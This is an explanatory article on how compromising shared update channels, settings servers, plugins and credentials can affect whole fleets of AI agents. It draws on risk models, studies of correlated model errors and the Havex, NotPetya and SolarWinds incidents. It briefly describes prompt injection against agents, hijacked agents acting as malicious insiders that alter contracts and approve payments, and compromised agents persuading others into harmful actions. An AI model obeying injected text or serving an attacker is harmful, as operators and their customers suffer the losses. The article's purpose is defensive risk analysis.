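# How one compromise can reach many AI agents through shared updates and controls

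## Agent fleets and the channels they share

An AI agent consists of a language model and the software that lets it plan, use tools and act in repeated steps. An agent asked to fix a broken program opens the files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail, whereas a chatbot only suggests a fix. Organisations run fleets of hundreds or thousands of agents, which usually send their requests to the same model, install updates from the same source and take tasks from the same coordinating software. This uniformity makes a fleet cheap to run, but it also lets anyone who gains control of a shared dependency change what every agent does without accessing the agents directly.

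Engineers who run power stations, waterworks and factories have faced a similar problem for decades. They too rely on computers that an outside company supplies and updates, and that staff often manage remotely. Their defences include checking updates before installing them, dividing networks into separate parts and building equipment that fails safely. How well those defences would protect a fleet of agents depends on what the agents share.

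### What each agent depends on

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, divide an agent into three parts. The model plans, the harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds back the results, and the scaffold adds memory, tools and access to outside services. An operator, the organisation that runs the agents and is accountable for them, can start any number of copies from one specification, so every copy inherits any flaw in it. Reid and colleagues note that a workforce of people who think independently has no equivalent to this shared flaw.

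Suppose five competing companies each run 2,000 coding agents, 10,000 in total. The companies keep separate networks and know nothing about one another's agents, but all five happen to use Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic is the vendor in this example and supplies both the model and the software around it. Each agent has six kinds of dependency.

| Dependency | Who can change it | When a change arrives | Whether the operator can refuse | Agents within reach |
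|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The vendor that hosts the model | When the operator switches models, or on the retirement date | For weeks or months | 10,000 |
| System prompt and settings | The operator's administrators, through the vendor's servers | Within about an hour | Yes, except for the vendor's own part | 2,000 from one administrator's account |
| Agent software and its packages | The vendor and the packages' authors | At the next start after an update | Yes, by fixing the version | 10,000 |
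| Skills and tools | Their authors, and whoever hosts a remote tool | At the next session, or at once for a remote tool | Yes, by stopping updates or disconnecting the tool | Every agent that uses them |
| Orchestration layer | The operator's administrators or the platform's vendor | With the next task | Only by disconnecting agents | 2,000, or more on a hosted platform |
| Credentials | The operator and the services that issue them | At the next request that uses them | Not if the issuer withdraws them | Every agent that shares a key |

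Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each model ID stands for one fixed snapshot, and an updated model ships under a new ID. An operator that writes the full ID into its configuration therefore chooses when its agents change models. Short names can refer to different models. OpenAI's *Changelog* states that requests for gpt-5.6 go to gpt-5.6-sol. According to Anthropic's documentation, "opus" in Claude Code can mean Opus 5.5 on Google Cloud's platform and Opus 4.6 on Microsoft's, unless the operator picks a model explicitly. Whoever controls which model a short name refers to can switch every agent that uses that name to a different model.

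Even with a full ID, the router that directs requests, the classifiers that screen them for safety and the logic that picks each next word can all change while the weights stay the same. Anthropic warns that behaviour may shift slightly when these parts change. An operator that sees only the answers will have trouble telling such a change from a change in the model.

Operators can also refuse a newer model only until the old one is retired. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model is retired, after which requests to it fail. On 23 November 2026 the company told customers that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, exactly 60 days later. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but previews may get only about two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns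 can shorten any of these periods. Cloud companies that resell Anthropic's models set their own retirement dates. A firm that runs openly published weights on its own machines avoids these deadlines but becomes responsible for guarding the weights file.

The system prompt is the set of standing instructions a model receives before any task, and settings determine things such as which commands an agent may run. Under Anthropic's *Server-managed settings*, someone with the Owner role edits the settings in a web console, and each copy of Claude Code fetches them from Anthropic's servers at startup and then every hour. An Owner at one of the five companies cannot change the other four companies' settings, but all five depend on the same servers to deliver them. A company can avoid this shared dependence by delivering settings through its own device-management system.

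It is less clear how far one change spreads inside a company. Anthropic's *Managed settings* describes a separate configuration for each group on the Enterprise plan, but *Server-managed settings* lists such configurations as not yet supported.

Some settings contain hooks, which are commands that the software runs automatically at set moments, such as after every file edit. In an interactive Claude Code session, the user has to approve new hooks before they take effect. When another program hosts the session, the change applies for that run without waiting for approval. The second case matters more for a large fleet, where most agents run with nobody watching. If an agent can't fetch its settings from the server, by default it uses the last settings it saved, or runs without server settings if it has never fetched any. An administrator can make it exit instead, but then an unreachable server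 keeps every agent in the company from starting.

The agent software changes more often than the model. According to Anthropic's setup guide, native installations of Claude Code check for updates at startup and periodically while running, install them in the background and switch to the new version at the next start. The default release channel delivers each version as soon as it comes out. A "stable" channel runs about a week behind and skips releases with major regressions. Operators can also stay on a chosen version or block updates. Agent software often runs inside other software that has its own update channels. Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, loads extensions from many authors. InfoQ's *VS Code 1.123 Adds Two-Hour Extension Update Delay* (2026) reports that since June 2026 the editor has waited two hours before automatically installing a new version of an extension. GitHub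 (2026) describes the delay as "a safety buffer" for teams, but it helps only if somebody spots a bad release and withdraws it within those two hours.

A skill is an installable package of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads for a particular job. Claude Code gets its skills through plugins, which may also contain hooks and connections to outside tools. Anthropic warns that a plugin can run any code with the user's privileges and that it cannot verify that plugins work as intended. Plugins from Anthropic's official marketplace update automatically by default, with a check in roughly the first ten minutes of a session. Plugins from third-party marketplaces do so only if someone turns this on. Giving a known publisher more trust is reasonable, but it means changes spread fastest from the one catalogue that comes with every installation.

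A tool on somebody else's server needs no update at all. Its owner can change what it sends back from one minute to the next, and that may include instructions to the model, a risk that the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* points out. (Cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand co-wrote that guidance.)

The orchestration layer assigns tasks to agents, passes messages between them and gives them tools and credentials. It is a control channel, which carries commands to agents already at work, whereas an update channel delivers new versions of components such as models or software. In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, banks, online marketplaces and start-ups, and came across none that deliberately connected agents across several departments. Coding was a partial exception, because commercial coding agents already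 start "worker" agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. For most fleets, the orchestration layer is therefore a smaller worry today than the model or the software updates, but that would change if firms began linking their agents together.

Credentials are the keys, tokens and certificates an agent uses to prove to a database or payment system that it is allowed access. They contain no instructions, but agents in a fleet can share them. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can steal keys that organisations never change, protect badly or give to several agents at once, and it recommends a separate cryptographic identity for each agent.

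### Compromising a channel and tricking an agent

A shared channel is any path by which one party can change or command many agents at once. An attacker compromises it by gaining that power without authorization, for instance by using an administrator's stolen login. The agents' software then accepts the attacker's changes or commands because they arrive by a path the operator configured it to trust.

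Most public discussion of attacks on agents is about prompt injection, in which an attacker plants malicious text where an agent will read it. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing email that gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Prompt injection has to work on each agent separately. The text must reach the agent, the model must follow it despite training and filters meant to prevent that, and the agent must have permission to do the harmful thing. Compromising one of the 10,000 coding agents this way therefore leaves the others unaffected. An attacker who controls the update server doesn't need any model to follow malicious text, and can compromise all 10,000 agents with almost no more effort than one.

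The two can overlap. If all 2,000 agents at one company read the same memory or document store, a single planted passage may reach them all, so the store is in effect a shared channel and it makes sense to protect it as one. A channel can also do damage without an attacker, because a vendor's mistake in an update reaches the same agents by the same path as a malicious update would. The record of faulty updates is therefore useful evidence about malicious ones.

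### Three different losses

"Compromise" covers several kinds of loss, and reports often group them together. Theft of the operator's credentials affects the agents themselves least. A malicious package on a developer's machine copies the keys stored there and sends them to an attacker. The agents keep working as before, while the attacker uses the keys elsewhere under an agent's name. The Australian Signals Directorate observes that behavioural guardrails around the agent do not help, because the attacker can bypass them. The operator has to replace the keys and look for signs that they were used.

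Loss of service means that the agents stop or can no longer do useful work. It can happen without anyone reading a file or altering an instruction. A broken update can cause it, and so can a sponge attack, which exhausts the fleet's computing power, memory or paid requests.

In the remaining case, the agents keep running with all their legitimate access but serve somebody else, against their operator's interests. The Australian Signals Directorate compares such an agent to a malicious insider, able to copy data out or switch off defences while appearing to work normally. In one of its scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool in a purchasing agent's workflow, gains the agent's overly broad permissions, then alters contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look ordinary because a trusted identity carried out every step. Recovery is slow because replacing a key or restarting a server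 does not undo what the agents did while compromised, and someone has to review those actions.

A thief who steals a login to the settings console could use it to take control of the fleet, but each step needs its own evidence. A headline about thousands of compromised agents may be based on a package that copied keys from thousands of machines, even if every agent did only what its operator asked.

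### The comparison with industrial control

Operational technology (OT) is the industrial term for computers and networks that monitor or control physical processes. Its workhorse is the programmable logic controller, a small, rugged computer that reads sensors, runs a program and sets valves, motors and switches accordingly, over and over. Engineers commonly describe where such a device sits with the Purdue model, which arranges a company's systems in levels. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with eight partner agencies, sets them out as follows:

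- Level 0: field devices, such as sensors and actuators, that touch the physical process.
- Level 1: local controllers, including programmable logic controllers.
- Level 2: supervision of one process or production line, including the screens that human operators watch.
- Level 3: supervision of a whole site, with its production records.
- Levels 4 and 5: the office and business networks.

Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, often on data exported from the plant. Machine learning at levels 0 to 3 is mostly narrower predictive models, such as those that spot a failing pump. So a typical agent today works well above the level of the valves, and whether it can affect them depends largely on the connections to lower levels, which engineers manage by dividing networks into zones.

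Industrial engineers also distinguish safety from security. CISA and its partners define safety as protecting people and property from the physical process, and security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Either can fail without the other. A boiler may burst because an engineer set its pressure limit too high, even if nobody has tampered with its controller. An intruder who forces a plant to close has seriously breached its security, but the staff may still shut it down without anyone getting hurt.

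Industrial computing is a better guide to agent fleets than ordinary office computing in three respects. Its software acts on the world, so a bad command has consequences that restoring a file cannot undo. Vendors and staff manage its equipment remotely, through central channels like those used for agent fleets. Finally, stopping can do harm, because a chemical process halted at the wrong moment can be more dangerous than one that keeps running. Some plants therefore have a separate safety instrumented system solely to bring the process to a safe stop. Stopping some agents is beginning to carry a similar risk. Reid and colleagues describe a trial at Telstra, the Australian telecommunications company, in which agents respond to an outage by moving critical network applications onto healthy hardware. Cutting off such an agent partway through could prolong the outage.

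It is unclear how many agents are in that position. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive work. Where operators follow that advice, switching off a suspect fleet does little harm, and industrial caution about shutdown mostly does not apply. However, the same guidance notes that agents increasingly support mission-critical work in infrastructure and defence. It recommends phased deployment, isolation, fail-safe defaults and the ability to return to a known good version, which are all familiar measures in industrial plants.

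The comparison is limited because agents and traditional controllers handle instructions differently. A traditional controller runs fixed logic, so the same inputs and internal state produce the same outputs, and an engineer can compare its program line by line with an approved copy. CISA notes that developers usually build randomness into language models, so the same request can bring different answers. An operator can confirm that a model file matches the one the vendor released, but learns little from this about how the model will behave in situations nobody tested. Agents also read language from many sources and may treat some of it as instructions, while a valve controller does not read language at all.

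Controllers and agents also differ in reach. A controller's wiring limits it to one process, and the machinery imposes physical limits, such as a pump's maximum speed. A single agent may have access to a company's code, email and payments at once, limited only by permissions that an administrator may forget to set.

For these reasons, the industrial record is most useful for understanding update servers, settings consoles and marketplaces, which distribute ordinary software to agents much as they would to any other machine. It is least useful for model weights, because no engineer can write out the approved logic to check them against.

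## How a shared channel changes the size of a loss

Suppose that all 10,000 coding agents in the earlier example get their updates through one channel, and that an attacker has a 1% chance of taking it over in any given year. Each year, the attacker gets either all the agents or none. If the agents are instead split evenly among four channels, with separate staff, servers and keys, and each channel has the same 1% chance of being taken over, the chance that all four escape is 0.99⁴, or 96.1%. The chance of losing at least some agents therefore rises from 1% to 3.9%. But to get all 10,000, the attacker would have to take over all four channels in the same year, and the chance of that is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million.

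| | One channel | Four independent channels |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing any agents | 1% | 3.9% |
| Chance of losing at least half the fleet | 1% | 0.06% |
| Chance of losing the whole fleet | 1% | 0.000001% |
| Average loss per year | 100 agents | 100 agents |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of years | 10,000 agents | About 2,650 agents |

Splitting the fleet doesn't change the average loss, because each agent still depends on one channel with a 1% chance of compromise. Splitting is therefore worthwhile only if losing 10,000 agents at once is worse than losing 2,500 on four separate occasions. It usually is, since an operator that loses a quarter of its agents can give their work to the rest. But each incident needs its own investigation, so a company whose agents do nothing critical might prefer one rare, large loss to four smaller ones.

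Almost all of the improvement depends on the channels being independent. If all four rely on the same service to sign their updates, and an attacker has a 0.1% chance of taking over that service, the chance of losing the whole fleet rises from one in 100 million to about one in 1,000. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure. The operator may not notice the problem, because it still has contracts with four different suppliers.

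### Why a larger fleet does not dilute a shared fault

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply similar reasoning to fleets of any size. Both work at the US Federal Reserve but write in their own names. Their main measure, expected shortfall, comes from financial risk management. It is the average loss over the worst 1 − τ of outcomes for a chosen level τ, so τ = 0.99 means the worst 1%. The last row of the table shows the expected shortfall at that level, which differs clearly between the two arrangements even though their average loss is the same.

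In their model, each agent's harm has two parts. One part is the agent's own bad luck, which has an average of μ and is unrelated to what happens to other agents. The other is a common shock, such as a bad model update, which happens with probability p and adds harm M to every agent at once. As the fleet grows, the agents' separate bad luck averages out, much as an insurer with thousands of scattered houses can predict its yearly fire claims. The shock doesn't average out, because it hits every agent or none. Nagaraj and Lee prove that, as the fleet grows, the expected shortfall of the average harm per agent tends to

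M p / (1 − τ) + μ

as long as p is no larger than 1 − τ. The ordinary expected loss is only M p + μ.

If a shock has probability p = 0.005 and adds M = 100 to the loss per agent, it raises the expected loss per agent by 100 × 0.005 = 0.5. At τ = 0.99, the expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 1% of outcomes, and the shock raises it by 0.5 / 0.01 = 50. The increase is half of 100 because the worst 1% includes every shock, and shocks make up half of it. Adding a million agents leaves this per-agent figure at 50, so the total harm grows in proportion to the number of agents.

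Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the mathematics is not new. Banks have long used similar models for loans that default together in a recession. Because the result is a theorem, the open questions are how large p is for real fleets and whether it stays fixed as a fleet grows.

For accidents, p may well stay fixed, but attackers choose their targets, and a shared channel becomes a more valuable target as more agents depend on it. Nagaraj and Lee calculate the fleet size above which the shared target becomes the better choice. With their illustrative numbers, that size is about 36 agents for an attacker who wants money and fears getting caught, and about five for one who mainly wants disruption. Above that size, each added agent makes an attack more attractive, so the risk per agent rises. They also warn against estimating p from past incidents, because most recorded attacks come from criminals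 who prefer easy targets, and the record contains little about the attackers most likely to go after a shared channel.

### When a compromise spreads between agents

A shared channel reaches its agents directly, but a compromise can also pass from one agent to the next through shared passwords, code repositories and tools. Nagaraj and Lee model this like an epidemic. Each agent has links to c other agents on average, and a compromise crosses each link with probability q. The branching ratio, β = cq, is roughly the number of further agents that each compromised agent infects early on. If β is below 1, the outbreak dies out after a few agents. If β is above 1, it can reach a share S of the fleet, however large the fleet is, where

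S = 1 − e^(−βS).

S appears on both sides because an agent's risk depends on how many others the attacker already controls. An agent escapes only if no compromise reaches it over any of its links. The probability of that is e^(−βS), which must equal the share of agents that escape, 1 − S. With 20 links per agent and a 10% chance of crossing each one, β is 2 and S is about 0.80, or 8,000 of the 10,000 agents. S rises steeply just above the threshold, from zero at β = 1 to 31% at β = 1.2 and 64% at β = 1.6.

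If the operator divides the fleet into m equal segments with no links between them, an outbreak from a single starting point stays in one segment. The attacker then gets at most S/m of the fleet, which for β = 2 and ten segments is 0.08, or 800 agents. This assumes that each agent still has 20 links, all within its own segment. If the operator instead cut every link between segments in a randomly connected fleet, each agent would keep about two links, β would drop to 0.2 and the outbreak would die out. Real fleets probably fall between these two cases, because agents on the same team already deal mostly with one another.

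The S/m cap fails if the attacker starts in several segments at once. An attacker who gets into three of the ten gains 24% of the fleet, and one who gets into all ten gains the full 80%. Getting into all ten takes little extra effort if one administrator's password opens every segment. Nagaraj and Lee write that without separate credentials, segmentation against such an attacker is "close to no segmentation at all", so they recommend separate credentials, identity systems and supply chains for each segment.

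The cap also fails if one channel crosses all the segments. An operator might separate its networks and passwords but still let every agent send messages to every other. A compromised agent could then talk others into harmful actions that they have permission to carry out. If each compromised agent persuades more than one other on average, the outbreak spreads through messages alone, and the number of segments makes no difference. Smaller risks can also add up. A fleet with β = 0.8 through technical links and 0.4 through messages has a total of 1.2, so an audit of the technical links alone would wrongly pass it as safe. (This addition assumes that a persuaded agent can go on to spread the compromise by both routes. If it can only pass on messages, the larger of the two numbers decides.)

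A shared update channel delivers the malicious version directly to every segment, so the compromise doesn't need to spread from one segment to another. The common-shock formula therefore applies, and the S/m cap is irrelevant.

The spread model also assumes that any two agents are equally likely to be linked. Real fleets have hubs, such as an orchestrator or a shared document store, and a compromise that reaches a hub can spread much faster. Nagaraj and Lee say that more realistic networks still have a threshold, but not necessarily at the same value, so an estimated β of 0.9 doesn't guarantee that a fleet is safe.

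### Actions that nobody can undo

An operator can roll back a bad code change, but it can't recall leaked customer records. Nagaraj and Lee derive a separate expected shortfall for irreversible harm in a large fleet:

θ [φ₀ + g (φ − φ₀)(1 − r) p / (1 − τ)]

Here θ is the harm from one irreversible action. An agent takes such an action with probability φ₀ in ordinary times, and an exposed agent does so with probability φ during a common shock. A share g of the fleet is exposed to the shock, and prevention removes a fraction r of the extra risk.

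The example uses θ = 1, φ₀ = 0.01, φ = 0.5, p = 0.03 and τ = 0.95. With the whole fleet exposed and no prevention, the result is 0.304. Halving the exposed share or removing half the extra risk lowers it to 0.157, and full prevention lowers it to 0.01. For a fleet of coding agents, prevention could mean taking away their permission to delete a production database. Reducing exposure could mean giving that permission to fewer agents, or sending each update to a small part of the fleet first. The formula doesn't include the number of agents or detection.

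Nagaraj and Lee leave out detection because they assume it comes only after the irreversible action. That assumption is reasonable for one agent and one instantaneous action, but too strong for a fleet. Ten thousand agents with the same bad update may not all act in the same second, so an alarm after the first deletion could save most of the other databases. It matters in practice whether a check comes early enough to block the action. Nagaraj and Lee count a person's mandatory approval before an action as prevention, whereas the same person reading a log an hour later would count as detection.

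Nagaraj and Lee argue that companies left to themselves will spend too little on prevention. In their model, a company considers the harm it may suffer, including harm that spreads to others and then returns, but ignores what others suffer. The more companies it can reach through chains of connections, the further its spending falls below the level that would be best for everyone. Talks between companies wouldn't fix this, because each company's most profitable choice is the same whatever the others do. They propose mandatory minimums that are higher for better-connected companies, which reduced expected harm by 39% in a simulation of 200 companies. The general argument is plausible, and it seems to apply to AI vendors too, since a vendor whose update disables its customers' agents bears only part of the harm. However, the model leaves out insurance premiums and damages claims, which may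 already push companies to spend more.

The 39% also depends on invented inputs, as do all the model's numerical examples. Nagaraj and Lee describe estimating real values as a largely unsolved problem. The probability of a fleet-wide event matters most and is the hardest to estimate, because an operator may have seen only one such event in its history, or none. A company can use the formulas to see which changes reduce the risk, but not to decide whether it needs four segments or forty.

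### The dispute over software monoculture

Security researchers made a similar argument in 2003, when most of the world's computers ran Microsoft Windows. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) called this a monoculture, like a farm that grows a single crop. It argued that spare machines protect against random faults but help little if they share a flaw and one attack can reach them all. It wanted governments to push for a wider mix of systems because the market had failed to produce one. Its publisher was a trade association that had opposed Microsoft in its antitrust case, but the argument about spare machines holds regardless.

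Critics answered that variety has its own drawbacks. In *Monoculture*, an exchange between Geer and Aucsmith (2003), Aucsmith pointed out that airlines standardise their fleets because that makes aircraft cheaper to buy and maintain, even though a design defect could then ground the whole fleet. Sommerfeld (2003), in a mailing-list post also titled *Monoculture*, argued that the more communication protocols a system has to support, the less time its programmers have for each, and the more likely it is that one contains a hidden flaw. Rich (2010), in *Thoughts on Diversity and False Diversity*, described the trade-off as a lower risk of one catastrophic failure in exchange for more places to attack. The four-channel example shows the same trade-off in numbers.

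Schneier (2010), who co-wrote the earlier argument, changed his mind on much of it in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*. He still considered monoculture dangerous but found three faults in the argument. First, computers with the same operating system differ in their firewalls, patches and settings, which is partly why the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, expertise is expensive, and experts can protect one system better than less skilled staff can protect two. Third, two systems provide far less variety than the hundreds of kinds of potato in South America, and an attacker can enter a mixed network through whichever system is weakest.

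Differences between local systems offer much less protection when an attack comes through a shared update channel, because a firewall that stops a worm will usually let a trusted update through.

The point about expertise is stronger. In the earlier example, four channels lose about 2,650 agents on average in the worst 1% of years. A single channel would match that if better protection cut its chance of compromise from 1% to roughly a quarter of 1%, which would also reduce its average yearly loss from 100 agents to about 26. In the worst 0.1% of years, however, the single channel would still lose all 10,000 agents, while the four would lose about 4,000. A well-guarded shared channel can therefore be the better choice for an operator that could survive losing its whole fleet. If such a loss would be intolerable, separate channels are safer, provided they are independent.

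The answer depends on how well people guard each system and how much harm a total loss would do, so comparisons with farming can't settle it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) also reject a quick analogy with crops. They study algorithms for decisions such as hiring and lending, and find some reasons to use a single algorithm and others to use several.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

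Using models from several vendors protects a fleet of agents against ordinary mistakes less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) similarly found, among 130 models, that mistakes grew more alike across developers as the models became more capable.

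In one unusual case, Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. Buying both models would have given an operator almost no variety.

More recent studies show how shared errors can limit the benefit of combining models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting couldn't identify which one. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) covers 67 leading models and reports that every model got some of the same open-ended mathematics and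 programming questions wrong. Comparing models two at a time understated how often this happened by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. Such questions were close to nonexistent on multiple-choice tests, so the format of a test can change how independent the same models appear to be.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why switching to a different model family may achieve little. The chance that two models both accept a false claim is

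p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept the same one 4% of the time. A correlation of 0.36 raises that to 9.8%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 brings it down only to 8.2%. Across 15 openly available models, Gorbett and colleagues found just such a drop in correlation, from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them. They read each model's judgement from its internal activity, using two kinds of classifier. With one, shared acceptance of false claims fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with the other it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing a more accurate second model may therefore help more than choosing one from a different family.

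These studies measured wrong answers, not compromises. If an attacker steals one vendor's signing key, another vendor's agents are unaffected, even if their answers are similar. A second vendor can therefore protect an operator against a compromised channel even if it does little to catch shared mistakes. This protection fails if both vendors' agents install the same software package or load skills from the same marketplace. It is less clear that a second vendor helps against misleading text. Nagaraj and Lee suspect that such text works across different models more easily than a technical exploit does, because it targets the task rather than the software, but they treat this as an open empirical question.

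## Compromised and faulty updates in industrial and business systems

Four well-documented incidents show how far a bad update can spread, how long people take to notice it and what limits the damage. Attackers were behind Havex (2013–14), NotPetya (2017) and SolarWinds (2020), while the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 was the company's mistake. None involved AI agents, but the bad updates reached customers through the same kinds of channel that agent software uses.

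### Altered installers for industrial equipment

Havex is malware that gives an attacker remote access to a computer. In 2013 and 2014, the group behind it hid it in software that three European suppliers offered to industrial customers on their websites. In *Havex Hunts For ICS/SCADA Systems*, a post for the Finnish security company F-Secure, Daavid (2014) concluded that the attackers had apparently exploited flaws in the websites' software to replace the genuine installers with altered ones. They could do this by controlling a download page, without control of the suppliers' source code. The altered installers still set up a working product, so customers had little reason to suspect anything.

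Netresec's *Full Disclosure of Havex Trojans* names the three suppliers. MESA Imaging, a Swiss maker of industrial cameras, had an altered driver on its site for about six weeks in June and July 2013. The other two, eWON in Belgium and MB Connect Line in Germany, sold tools for maintaining industrial equipment remotely. eWON's altered program was available for ten days in January 2014. MB Connect Line said its altered software was available from 16 to 23 April 2014, slightly less than the ten days or so estimated in Symantec's *Dragonfly*.

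Symantec counted 250 downloads of eWON's program and gave no figure for the other two suppliers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, and their associates put malware on more than 17,000 devices. That total also includes victims of phishing emails and compromised websites, so it doesn't show how many customers the altered installers reached.

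Investigators described the harm from Havex as spying. One component searched the network for industrial equipment using OPC, a standard that lets Windows programs communicate with it. According to CISA's *ICS Focused Malware* (2014), none of the versions that the agency's analysts examined could control the equipment or change its settings. In their tests, however, the component sometimes crashed several common OPC programs. A plant that relied on one of those programs could therefore have lost part of its monitoring, even though the malware was meant only to collect information.

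eWON noticed the intrusion soon after it began. F-Secure uncovered more of the campaign by collecting 88 versions of Havex and tracing the 146 servers they contacted. The damage stayed limited partly because customers had to visit a website and choose to download something, so the number of victims could grow only as fast as customers came. But 250 downloads may understate what the attackers could reach. eWON said that the malware could, under restricted conditions, capture a customer's login to its remote maintenance service, which would have given the attackers a path to the equipment that customer maintained.

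### NotPetya's spread from one accounting program

Firms in Ukraine used the program M.E.Doc, which regularly checked its supplier's server for updates, to send tax information to the government. The most detailed public account of how attackers took over this update channel is in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020), which charges six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The indictment contains allegations, not court findings.

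Prosecutors allege that the attackers gained access to M.E.Doc's code and altered its update files on 14 April, 15 May and 21 June 2017. The April file collected the official identification numbers of the companies that installed it, so the attackers could learn whom they had reached. On 27 June they diverted update requests to their own server in France. For 3 hours and 17 minutes, computers that requested an update received NotPetya, which made their files unreadable and displayed a ransom demand. The attackers had no way to restore the files, even for victims who paid.

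The number of computers that received NotPetya directly from the update channel is not publicly known. Once inside a network, it spread by using stolen passwords and exploiting two flaws in Windows, so the number of M.E.Doc users is a poor guide to the number of victims. According to a New Jersey Courts summary of the drug company Merck's dispute with its insurers, NotPetya spread to at least 64 countries and infected more than 40,000 machines at Merck, which used M.E.Doc in Ukraine.

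The Danish shipping group Maersk had a similar experience. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Petya Ransomware Cyber-Attack on Maersk* traces the infection to an M.E.Doc update on a computer in Maersk's Odessa offices, from which the malware spread across the whole network. Maersk's shipping line briefly couldn't take new electronic bookings on its own systems. Fortune (2017) cited a Dutch broadcaster's report that the attack had hit 17 of the group's container terminals, including two in Rotterdam. *World's biggest shipping company counts cost of cyberattack* (2017) reports that the company later put its costs at $250 million to $300 million.

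NotPetya could also disable computers at organisations that didn't use M.E.Doc. Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, caught it through a connection to another organisation's infected network. Its first computer was infected at 7:23 a.m. local time, just over two hours after the attackers began delivering the malware in Ukraine. Its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems were down for about a week, and some administrative systems for almost a month. Prosecutors estimated the costs at more than $2 million for Heritage Valley, about $400 million for FedEx and more than $500 million for an unnamed American drug maker.

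Both of the mechanisms that Nagaraj and Lee model separately contributed to these losses. The update channel delivered a common shock to many companies at once, and an outbreak then spread from each infected company. The attackers stopped delivering NotPetya after three hours, but the outbreaks continued. Maersk contained its outbreak by shutting down several systems, which also stopped the work that depended on them.

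Whether physical operations continued depended on how much they relied on office computers. The Russian oil company Rosneft said the attack hit its servers but did not affect oil production, whereas Merck's infection caused "massive disruptions" to its global operations. A company can therefore have to stop work even if malware never reaches its machinery, because staff can no longer see orders, schedules or the contents of a container.

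Victims noticed NotPetya within hours because it locked their screens. By then, the first altered update file had been circulating for 74 days. The attackers could have stayed hidden longer if they had wanted to spy rather than destroy.

### The SolarWinds backdoor and the customers it reached

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to monitor their networks. In December 2020, SolarWinds disclosed in a filing with the US securities regulator (*Form 8-K*, 2020) that an attacker had compromised the system that turns Orion's source code into finished software. During that process, the attacker added a backdoor (hidden behaviour that its author can activate later). The stored source code did not contain the backdoor, so a programmer reviewing that code would have found nothing wrong.

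SolarWinds then signed the altered updates as its own. A digital signature lets a customer confirm who released a file and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. The attacker had inserted the backdoor before the signing, so the customers' checks worked as designed and still accepted the updates.

The company released the altered updates between March and June 2020. It wrote to about 33,000 customers and estimated that fewer than 18,000 of them had installed an affected version. Journalists often reported the 18,000 figure as the number of organisations hacked, a mistake that SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* corrected. The company later estimated that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 customers through the backdoor.

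Part of the gap came from customers who downloaded an affected version but never installed it, or who ran it on servers without internet access. The attackers' choices also explain much of it. The backdoor lay dormant for a time, then contacted them for instructions, and they pursued only the organisations that interested them. CISA (2021), in a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, described their main aim as reading sensitive but unclassified communications and finding more software suppliers to attack. An attacker who wanted disruption would have had no reason to be so selective. The low share of victims is therefore poor evidence that customers' defences worked, and an operator planning for a similar attack on its agents should assume that the attacker could use every agent with the bad update.

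CSIS's *Lessons Learned from a Cyberattack* reports that in early 2021 a White House official put the count at about 100 private organisations and nine federal agencies, slightly more than the company's figure. The two counts may not cover exactly the same intrusions, but both are less than 1% of 18,000.

In December 2020, the security company FireEye was investigating a breach of its own network when it found that someone had corrupted updates to SolarWinds' Orion software. The first corrupted update had gone out about nine months earlier. The US government's EINSTEIN system, which monitors traffic entering and leaving federal networks, had missed the attack because it looked for known signs of malicious activity, and nobody had yet identified any for this backdoor. CISA noted that commercial tools designed to spot unusual behaviour had also missed it.

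A fairly simple measure stopped the backdoor in some networks. CISA had seen victims whose firewalls blocked all outgoing connections from Orion's servers, and it agreed that doing so would have neutralised the backdoor. SolarWinds' chief executive told Wyden's office that those servers didn't need to contact unknown machines on the internet. Most customers could therefore have cut off the access the attackers relied on without losing much. This measure is harder to apply to software that needs the open internet to work, and CISA warned that some agencies couldn't adopt it even for Orion.

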